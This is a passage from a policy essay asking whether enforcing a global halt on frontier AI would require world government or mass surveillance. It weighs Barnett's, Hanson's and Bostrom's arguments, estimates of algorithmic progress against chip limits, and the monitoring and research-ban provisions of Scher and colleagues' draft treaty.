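Barnett said he was baffled by this confidence. He said that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that Germany, the Soviet Union and China all had totalitarian governments in the last century. He added that states have grown larger and more intrusive over the past two hundred years, and that people have organised on ever larger scales, from tribes to multinational bodies. His examples show that totalitarian states are common, but they are much weaker evidence that rival states will accept a common ruler. Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed little willingness to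 obey a higher authority.

Barnett also repeated his argument to Alexander that expecting a halt to collapse is a reason not to campaign for one. The reader replied that a pause could be worth having even if it was not indefinite. Ten years of extra safety research might be useful even if the halt collapsed in the eleventh year, provided the sudden return to development did not cancel the gain. Barnett did not really dispute this, since he had written only against long pauses.

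David Manheim thought Belrose was attacking a proposal he had never made. He complained that she had described a temporary measure by some countries, whereas he wanted a stop-gap that would give governments time to agree on stronger international regulation, which she said she supported. Belrose answered that the two measures seemed the same to her.

Manheim wanted strong restrictions on dangerous systems to last indefinitely, but he would have let developers build any particular kind of AI that experts had found safe. He compared this with banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work that leads to better power plants. Countries would have less reason to defect from such an arrangement, because they could still grow rich from approved AI. They would also avoid the moment Barnett feared, when someone must decide to end the whole ban at once. But just as many countries would have to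 obey, and for longer. Manheim also wanted governments to prepare in advance the means to stop AI, because he thought they could not create them quickly once something had gone wrong.

### Hanson's case against milder rules

Later in 2026 Hanson extended the argument to policies much gentler than a halt. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, he considered a regulator that did little to limit what AI could do, watched only the most powerful systems and managed who could build them and how. He wrote that even this would "in effect require a world government". He estimated that the cost of a given AI capability was falling about tenfold a year, so many countries would soon be able to build such systems, and the regulator would need power over all of them. So far countries have mostly let global regulators scold or nudge, and have very rarely let them force anyone to comply.

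Hanson also thought the word "pause" misleading, because the rules would last as long as regulators kept expressing concern. That could be a very long time, since researchers show few signs of being close to reliably controlling AI. He saw a real risk that an AI agency would end up supervising most computing, because regulators tend to widen their own powers and no clear line separates AI from other software.

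"World government" is too strong a term for such a regulator, though Hanson is right that it would be unusual. Many countries can follow the same rule without a single authority governing them. The UN Security Council can already impose binding sanctions on any member state, and few people would call it a world government, chiefly because five countries can veto its decisions. From 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, largely by pressuring companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands, which it does not govern. If the United States and China agreed on rules for AI, they could use similar methods against most other countries.

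A small country forced to comply might not notice much difference between this arrangement and a world government, but the United States and China certainly would. Neither would have an authority above it, and either could leave, so the arrangement would be less tyrannical than a world government but much less secure.

Several of Hanson's readers thought he had ignored the harm a halt might prevent. One asked why a stifling global bureaucracy, even one that held back growth for centuries, would be worse than the collapse of civilisation. Hanson had acknowledged in the post that a bad enough problem can justify risky and damaging remedies. In the discussion he said he thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone soon. Another reader complained that leading advocates of a pause openly admit most of the dangers he listed and still consider it the least bad option. Some of them do, but admitting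 the dangers does not reduce them.

### The nuclear precedent

Barnett ended his essay with the example of Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell concluded that the West should threaten Moscow with a nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government, because he believed nuclear war would otherwise destroy humanity. The war did not come, and Russell changed his mind. Barnett meant this as a warning to people convinced that AI justifies extreme measures. It also gives reason to doubt his own premises, since Russell was wrong to think that only a world government could contain a dangerous technology.

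One of Hanson's readers made the same point directly, arguing that countries have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. The weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today.

Hanson replied that the ability and inputs needed to make nuclear weapons had always been far more limited than those needed for AI. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country can produce only in specialised plants. Households and ordinary businesses never use either material, but computer chips are everywhere. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas a stolen bomb is a single weapon. An agreement on AI would therefore need stricter controls than the nuclear ones, applied to much more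 common goods.

This reply will probably become stronger with time. For now, the narrow supply chain makes advanced chips easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine. But that helps only while frontier AI needs many such chips.

The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (August 2026) argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved little. Five recognised powers had the bomb when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired it since. According to the article, American power did far more than the treaty to stop the spread, because most American allies gave up the idea of nuclear weapons in exchange for protection. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are now discussing building their own.

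This probably understates the nuclear treaty's effect, since its inspections also let countries reassure their neighbors. But even if the article is right, American alliances kept Germany, Japan and South Korea from building bombs, and those alliances are not a world government. The article gives more reason to doubt the prospects of an AI treaty than to think a halt would require a world government. The United States could offer its allies protection while keeping its own nuclear weapons, which the treaty allowed. In a worldwide AI halt, the leading countries would have to give up the technology themselves, and it is unclear what they could offer a country that expected AI to make it rich.

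### Bostrom's warning about enforcement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of uncontrolled AI, has also warned about what enforcing a pause could lead to. He does so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), though his main concern there is the harm of delay. He asks how soon people alive today should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them and that they will die anyway without it.

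His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence at once would kill everyone with probability *x*. It would still lengthen the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

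which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, *x* would have to be below one third.

Waiting can still make sense if safety research reduces the risk. When Bostrom adds safety progress to the model, the best delay is typically less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases he recommends moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Barnett's argument would not apply to such a short pause.

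Bostrom then lists ways a real pause could go wrong. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce it, and the world might become more totalitarian as a result. A moratorium that leaders presented as brief might become permanent, or an exemption for national security might move AI work from companies to the military. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and his models of timing leave them out.

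One reader dismissed most of the list as straw men. The reader argued that governments control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centers are no harder to control for now. In the reader's view, a pause that countries cheated on, or that ended in a sudden leap in capability, would be a failed pause. But campaigners will get whatever pause governments agree on, so they have to consider the chance that it will be a bad one.

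In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected to Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a whole because he read it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's warning about enforcement, however, does not depend on that argument. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not defend its exclusive focus on existing people as the correct view, or as the one he would endorse overall. Someone who also counted future generations might accept a much longer delay. Two decades ago, Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point could justify waiting more than ten million years. A halt lasting even a small fraction of that time would face all the enforcement problems Barnett describes.

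## Would data-center inspection grow into mass surveillance?

Data-center inspection would not need to grow into mass surveillance in the first few years of a halt. Training frontier AI requires many thousands of advanced chips, and inspectors can look for clusters that large without watching the public. The worry is that algorithmic progress may later force inspectors to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to watch anyone who owns a good computer.

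### Who would deal with inspectors

During training, an H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP, smaller than the largest runs of 2025, would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. They would draw more than 35 megawatts, which would be hard to hide, and an inspector could also trace the chips from the few companies that make them.

Under targeted inspection, makers of advanced chips and lithography machines would report what they produced and who bought it. Owners of large data centers would admit inspectors and keep records of their customers' biggest jobs, and frontier developers would disclose what they planned to train. Inspectors would not monitor people who use a chatbot, play games on a home GPU or run a downloaded model on their own computer. They would also ignore most companies that rent computers for websites or payrolls, although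 the data center might have to check that such a customer wasn't secretly training a model, ideally without reading the customer's data.

A university or start-up with a few dozen chips falls between the giant sites and the general public. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. About 290 chips could finish a run of that size in 100 days, using about as much electricity as 300 American homes. Satellites would not pick out such a cluster, so a government would have to find it through sales records or informants. Inspectors therefore could not enforce that limit even now by watching only the giant sites, though they still would not need to watch the public.

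One reader of Barnett's 2023 essay thought a scheme like this might last for centuries. If AI in 2230 had hardly changed since 2030, the reader's first guess would be that people had developed strong norms against building it and that governments had monitored the hardware and its supply chain. The reader saw no particular reason to expect a police state.

### Barnett's falling-cost argument

Barnett expected one because he thought advanced AI would become too cheap to control. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate was that the human brain does 10^15 operations a second. Barnett inferred from Carlsmith's work that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which a brain working at that rate would take about 32 years to do. He put the 2023 price of that much computing at around $1 million, which many companies and some individuals could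 afford.

Nobody can train human-level AI with that little compute using present methods. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much and falls well short of a person at many tasks. Barnett's figure is a guess about what better methods will eventually allow, based on the human brain, which runs on 12 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms.

He then argued that a ban could not keep the price of computation high. That price has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its former level, about three and a half halvings would bring it back down, which would take seven to ten years at the historical rate. After that, people around the world could train frontier AI despite the ban.

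The hardware part of the argument is the easier one to answer. Hardware gets cheaper because a few companies spend enormous sums on better chips and the machines that make them, and a government that can count those companies' products can also forbid them to improve the designs. Another participant in the 2023 debate agreed that an endless halt would need a global police state if research and hardware progress continued, but thought banning those too would be much easier.

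Algorithmic progress is harder to stop. Barnett cited a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the same study and gives its 80 percent interval, equivalent to a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 6 times. Barnett thought this progress came mostly from small experiments and ideas that researchers published online. He wrote that to stop it, governments would probably need unprecedented monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech.

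His argument therefore leads to surveillance either way. Governments could let research continue and monitor more and more computers, or they could monitor the researchers instead, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would partly do.

### From 79 years to 12 hours

Suppose, purely for illustration, that some training run needs 10^24 FLOP today and that the requirement falls to a third every year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. After ten years, the same run would need

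10^24 / 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

A single chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 79 years to finish the first run and about 12 hours to finish the second, which would use too little electricity for a power company to notice.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the requirement fell sixfold every year, the chip would need 41 seconds after ten years. If it fell twentyfold, the training run would shrink to about 10^11 operations, which a phone can do in less than a second. It is hard to believe that anyone could train a capable model with so little computation, so a trend that steep must level off well before then. Recent estimates of the rate are nevertheless in this range.

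Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the compute used to train it, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, which gives an improvement of about six times a year. When they looked only at the models with the best methods of their time, they got about nine.

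The estimate of *k* is weak because Ho and colleagues could base it only on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family implied a fourfold improvement per year and another a twentyfold improvement. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a range of 1 to 50, so their results do not rule out the older figure of three.

An inspector would most like to know how soon others can cheaply reproduce a capability that one company already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. For each of several capability levels, a MIRI researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute requirement fell by a median factor of 16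 per year and a weighted average factor of about 60. The researcher forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

The individual lines are not very convincing. In the full results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the improvement was about twofold a year at one level of capability and 30,000-fold at the level just below it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that this spread showed the method was unreliable. He added that companies increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests, and that some newer models use less computing in training but more each time someone uses them. But he agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and his own forecast for one level of capability implied that the computing needed for training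 would fall about 13-fold in a year.

Even if these catch-up rates are right, they may not apply to an AI that nobody has built. Developers often catch up by distillation, in which they train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. If a halt had prevented anyone from building superintelligence, developers would have no superintelligent model to distill. A commenter on the MIRI post similarly argued that the implications for governance would be less dire if cheap models depended on expensive ones.

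That helps only if the halt comes in time. Any dangerous capability that existing models have would still quickly become cheaper to reproduce, because developers could use those models to train new ones.

### Would progress continue under a halt?

All these rates come from years in which companies could buy more chips and test ideas at large scale. Epoch AI's best guess for overall progress is ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though Epoch questions what this figure measures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. The two models don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

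One possible explanation is that some inventions help more as training runs get bigger. Researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To get the same result, a modern Transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern continued up to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold, and most of it would come from two changes in method. Developers may therefore have made a couple of large discoveries and then gained more from them each year as they bought more chips.

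Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that without growth in compute, the apparent improvement in algorithms would have been much smaller. If so, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress even if no one policed researchers. This is the best reason to doubt Barnett's forecast, since he assumed algorithmic progress would continue in small laboratories regardless.

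But the evidence for it is weak. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the claim about 10^23 extrapolates by a factor of 100,000. That extrapolation also gives progress of only 2.23 times a year at that scale, well below Epoch AI's best guess, so something else probably contributes. It is most likely better training data, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Companies spend billions of dollars on such data. They would have less reason to if they could not train new frontier models, but they could still improve the models they were allowed to train.

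Small experiments would also continue unless governments banned them. A run of 10^18 FLOP takes one chip about 42 minutes, so a graduate student could try hundreds of ideas in a month. A halt would forbid testing them at 10^26 FLOP, so the student would struggle to find out which ones worked at that scale. Some of them presumably would, and someone who broke the halt years later could try the most promising ones together.

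Existing AI models could keep research going too. Epoch AI considers it plausible, though very uncertain, that AI systems doing AI research could make progress self-accelerating, unless a shortage of chips for experiments held them back. A halt would be designed to create that shortage. Progress would probably slow a good deal without stopping, but nobody has observed a halt, so any specific rate is a guess.

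### Bostrom's "freedom tag"

Barnett illustrated what a global police state might involve by quoting Nick Bostrom's description of a surveillance device that everyone would have to wear. The description comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

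Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the world's present condition, in which states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

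Nick Bostrom argued that if a new technology let any individual kill millions, states would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack. He imagined a "freedom tag" worn around everyone's neck, with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to "freedom officers", who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that at $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world income.

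Bostrom described this system without recommending that anyone build it. He listed its dangers, including despots who could no longer be overthrown, and offered "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He claimed only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He suggested starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. He also proposed that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. This resembles keeping AI chips in monitored data centers and renting them out.

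Bostrom did go beyond neutral description, though. He argued that governments might have to build a surveillance system before the danger appeared and keep it on standby, since they could not build one within days. He admitted that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", but still thought the added risk might be worth accepting. A reader in an early online discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, called the wearable tag an extreme hypothetical and predicted that people would report it as a policy recommendation. Some critics have done so or come close. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attributed a "plan" to Bostrom, and its author later conceded that the language had been sloppy.

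Bostrom did not propose the tag as a remedy for a race to build superintelligence. In a footnote, he classed such a race with dangers that arise because powerful actors have an incentive to take risks. He wrote that surveillance of ordinary citizens does little about those dangers and might make conflict between states worse. Such dangers require a way to make states cooperate.

The falling costs Barnett describes would change that. Once one person could train a dangerous AI at home, the danger would resemble that of a homemade nuclear bomb, and Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would begin to apply. The argument would still be somewhat weaker for AI, because it rests on a few fanatics who don't care whether they are punished. Most people who illegally trained an AI would probably want to get rich, and the threat of prison can deter them. But deterring most of them would not be enough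 if a single success could kill everyone.

### How long could targeted inspection last?

Suppose a dangerous AI would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. This figure is arbitrary, but it is set at a thousand times Barnett's because developers have already trained models with well over 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe. The training run would occupy about 79,000 H100 chips for a year. The table shows how many years would pass before a smaller group of chips could do the same job in a year.

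| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1,000 chips | 16 chips | One chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (a guess at progress under a halt) | 11 | 21 | 28 |
| 3 times (the older historical trend) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 times (MIRI Technical Governance Team) | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

A company or government might be able to hide 1,000 chips. Inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites until that few were enough to train a dangerous AI. After that, they would have to account for nearly every advanced chip and investigate smuggling. This would be more intrusive, but would still concern dealers and owners of expensive equipment. Scher and colleagues would let people keep at most 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Once 16 were enough to train a dangerous AI, people could do so without breaking the limit, and governments would have to lower it until it affected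 individuals.

The two bottom rows are probably too pessimistic, since they are based on progress being as fast under a halt as it was in open competition. The starting compute requirement matters less than how fast it falls. If the dangerous run needed ten times as much compute at the start, inspectors would gain about two more years with the requirement falling by a factor of three each year, and nearly six with it falling by a factor of 1.5.

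Targeted inspection would probably be enough for a halt of five years or so, unless progress stayed close to its fastest recent estimates. For a halt of thirty years, governments would have to hold the yearly improvement to about 1.33 times, less than half the older historical trend, to keep 16 chips from being sufficient. A cap on large experiments might achieve this, but it would be rash to count on it, and governments that wanted to be sure would also have to restrict research.

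Even then, governments would have alternatives to watching people at home. They could end the halt, or order manufacturers to sell the public only weaker chips, which would limit what people could own without requiring anyone to monitor how they used it. One of Barnett's readers expected that by the time such an order became necessary, people would have had long enough to get used to tighter limits on personal computing. The powerful chips already in private hands would remain a problem, at least until they wore out.

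## What would a detailed draft treaty monitor and forbid?

The fifteen-article draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would forbid large training runs and most research into more capable general-purpose AI. To enforce this, governments would monitor clusters of AI chips, the factories that make the chips, and thousands of researchers. People who only use AI would hardly notice this monitoring. The draft's numbers are guesses that Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to change.

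### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision because the Council would act by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Council would appoint the body's director-general for four years and could dismiss them. In an emergency, the director-general alone could lower a compute threshold or widen the research ban, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

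Other member states would have far less say. The Council could invite them to its discussions, and they could suggest amendments, but an amendment would bind every member as soon as the Council agreed on it. If Brazil joined, for example, the United States and China could later change the treaty without its consent. The UN Charter also favors a few great powers, but amending it requires ratification by two thirds of all members.

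Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can keep up with the technology, and they expect the Council to admit other powerful states. For everyone outside the Council, this arrangement is closer to a world government than most treaties are.

### What developers could still train

The limits on training would apply to companies, universities and government agencies. Before training a medium-sized model, using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose all its code and let the technical body's staff examine its data under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing, whether the developer was a start-up in Texas or one in Shanghai.

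The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if the model showed worrying abilities.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could stop people from using these models, so their draft treaty would only prevent large improvements to them. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Most people would keep roughly the chatbots they had when the treaty took effect.

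### How many chips could a person keep?

An individual could keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, outside a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit equals between 48 and 160 home computers. That is also about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster, so the limit would restrict some academics but almost no home users.

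Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limit half as high. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website for their 2025 book, they propose making it illegal to own more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs". Nine would cost at least $270,000. They admit that people would lose something, but argue that it is better to hamper a few interesting projects by setting the limit too low than to kill everyone by setting it too high.

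The word "say" rightly signals that nobody has derived the number eight from evidence about what is dangerous. Scher and colleagues at least show how their limit on chips fits their limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently on low-precision arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Eight chips would take twice as long. They mention eight as a limit they might need later, which the director-general could impose immediately for thirty days.

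Below the limit, the draft relies mostly on trust. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice people buying up chips, but Scher and colleagues decided against requiring every powerful chip to be registered. Someone with 16 H100s in a garage could train past 10^22 FLOP in just over a week without permission, and probably no one would find out. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think models of that size are harmless with present methods. This leniency is good evidence against the charge that the draft requires mass surveillance, though it depends on methods not improving much.

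Anyone holding chips above the limit would have to declare them and keep them in a monitored facility. Large data centers could stay in place and in private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters would often have to move their chips to someone else's building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation. Owners would also need approval to transfer chips, and officials would have to certify the destruction of broken ones.

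To find undeclared clusters, governments would check several years of sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and watch repair shops and smugglers. Police might pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the rest, although the treaty sets a deadline of 120 days for every cluster over the limit.

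Searches for these smallest clusters would resemble a drug investigation more than arms control, with informants and undercover officers looking into start-ups and university departments. Most democracies already permit such methods against suspected criminals. But the searches would affect far more people than inspections of a few dozen giant data centers, and still more if the limit fell.

### Inspectors, spies and informants

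Operators of declared data centers would have to accept continuous checks, by on-site inspectors or by cameras and sensors, to show that no one was using the chips for forbidden training. If the technical body could not verify this, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The rules would also cover military and intelligence sites, but foreign inspectors might get less physical access to them. Chip factories would have similar supervision, and the Council could cap how many AI chips they made each year.

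A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. While inspectors waited, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, however, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The consensus rule would make the AI draft easier for both countries to accept, but it would give inspectors the least power over the countries most able to cheat.

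Both countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's "national technical means", a term from nuclear arms control usually associated with satellites. Scher and colleagues define it to include cyber and signals collection. Under a literal reading, the United States would promise not to obstruct some Chinese hacking of American computers, provided the hacking followed international law, and China would make the same promise about American hacking. The targets might include ordinary employees of an AI company.

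The treaty would also protect anyone who reported a violation, including employees, suppliers, officials, and their families. Employers could not enforce secrecy agreements against them, and other member countries would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues considered cash rewards but noted that these might look like payments for betraying one's country. The Chinese or American government would very likely treat an engineer who exposed a secret military project to the other side as a spy.

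Still, whistleblower protection is one of the few parts of the draft that give citizens power against their own government. More troublingly, Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders promote reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, and the people reported would include coworkers and neighbors.

### Countries that stay out or leave

No one could force a country to sign, but countries that didn't sign would lose access to much of modern computing. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or newer. Read literally, that rule covers the processors in nearly every current phone and laptop, so a government's refusal to sign could hurt its whole population.

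Members could also use trade sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat.

Under the draft, members would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. One of Yudkowsky's critics imagined Uganda training an AI to cure a local disease. If that project took more than 10^24 FLOP, members would presume it was aimed at superintelligence, whatever Uganda said. Uganda could apply for a medical exemption only if it joined the treaty. Because of the presumption, members would not have to prove what a foreign government intends, which would often be impossible, and the accused country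 would bear the harm of any mistake.

A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable every large cluster of AI chips on its territory, along with advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea, whose economy relies heavily on chip factories, would find it very hard to leave. Any country that left would still face sanctions or force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They worry that one withdrawal could restart the race, which is plausible.

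Most members could leave the treaty only by dismantling an industry, which is the draft's strongest support for critics who equate such an agreement with world government. The same terms would formally bind the two great powers, but only threats from the other could make either one comply.

### When the forbidden thing is an idea

Matthew Barnett warned in 2023 that stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing what is ordinarily free speech. The draft would require such policing, since members would have to stop people in their territory from carrying out, funding, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A professor could break the law by giving a lecture, or a student by publishing a blog post, even if neither used an AI chip.

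The ban has four main targets:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over many small sites
- better designs for AI chips
- better ways to manufacture them

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would remain legal. The technical body could also place research in a milder category, which would let scientists continue while their government monitored the work and shared it with the technical body.

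These boundaries would be difficult to follow. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to train a model on X-rays may discover that it also works on language. She could ask the technical body for a ruling, but the director-general could change the rules the next day. Yudkowsky argues that lawful force is defensible because people can predict and avoid it. A ban on ideas would be much harder to predict and avoid if its boundary could move.

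Each country would set up an agency to punish violations and keep in touch with scientists in neighboring fields. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on the forbidden subjects, track their employment, and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues would let a scientist's home government supervise the interviews. They say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that governments might treat a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

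How many people this would affect depends on where officials draw the line. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Tracking 5,000 specialists would be intrusive for them but far narrower than watching the general public. It would also differ from the usual idea of targeted inspection, because officials would be watching people for what they know, without suspecting them of anything.

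Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. First, the compute needed for a given capability is steadily falling. Second, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such discovery might give inspectors little warning. Third, someone might invent a different kind of AI that needs few chips from the start.

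Some of Hanson's readers supported part of this reasoning, though they were arguing that a pause would fail. One machine-learning engineer wrote that the field had more ideas than computers to test them on, so a pause would give researchers time to catch up. Another reader thought that people with gaming PCs at home could overtake today's leading research within months if governments stopped the big laboratories. That timeline is hard to believe because small experiments predict large ones poorly, but a treaty that capped only training would leave those people free to try.

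Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without anyone noticing. They hope most scientists would obey a ban on such research, since most want a legal job and the respect of their colleagues, and governments could pay some of them to do other work. In the 1990s an international center funded former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Such a ban might slow progress a good deal without a police state, but to stop it completely, governments would need something much closer to what Barnett described.

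Barnett also feared that the damage would outlast the halt. He noted that, decades after reunification, people in the former East Germany are still much more likely than other Germans to vote for socialist politicians. This is weak evidence about a ban that would mainly affect specialists, but scientists who had spent twenty years learning not to publish might be slow to start again.

### The precedent of nuclear secrets

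The closest precedent Scher and colleagues offer is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret" in the United States. A physicist who works out a bomb design from public textbooks may not publish it, even if no official has classified it. The act provided for fines and prison.

Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the Supreme Court never ruled. American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, so AI researchers could probably bring a serious challenge.

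The precedent shows that a democracy can keep a ban on ideas for eighty years and remain a democracy. But nuclear weapons research began in secret government projects, whose researchers accepted secrecy as part of the job. AI researchers have published their methods openly for decades, and products used by hundreds of millions of people rely on those methods. A leaked bomb design also does limited harm, because a bomb maker still needs uranium or plutonium. If algorithms became efficient enough, a leaked AI method could be all that someone with a few chips still needed, and governments would be tempted to enforce secrecy far more harshly.

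Cryptography may be a better comparison. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption methods as munitions and controlled their export, and it has issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptographic patents. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as precedents, but acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Strong encryption spread despite the controls and now protects ordinary online shopping.

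### Is AI 2040 a lighter alternative?

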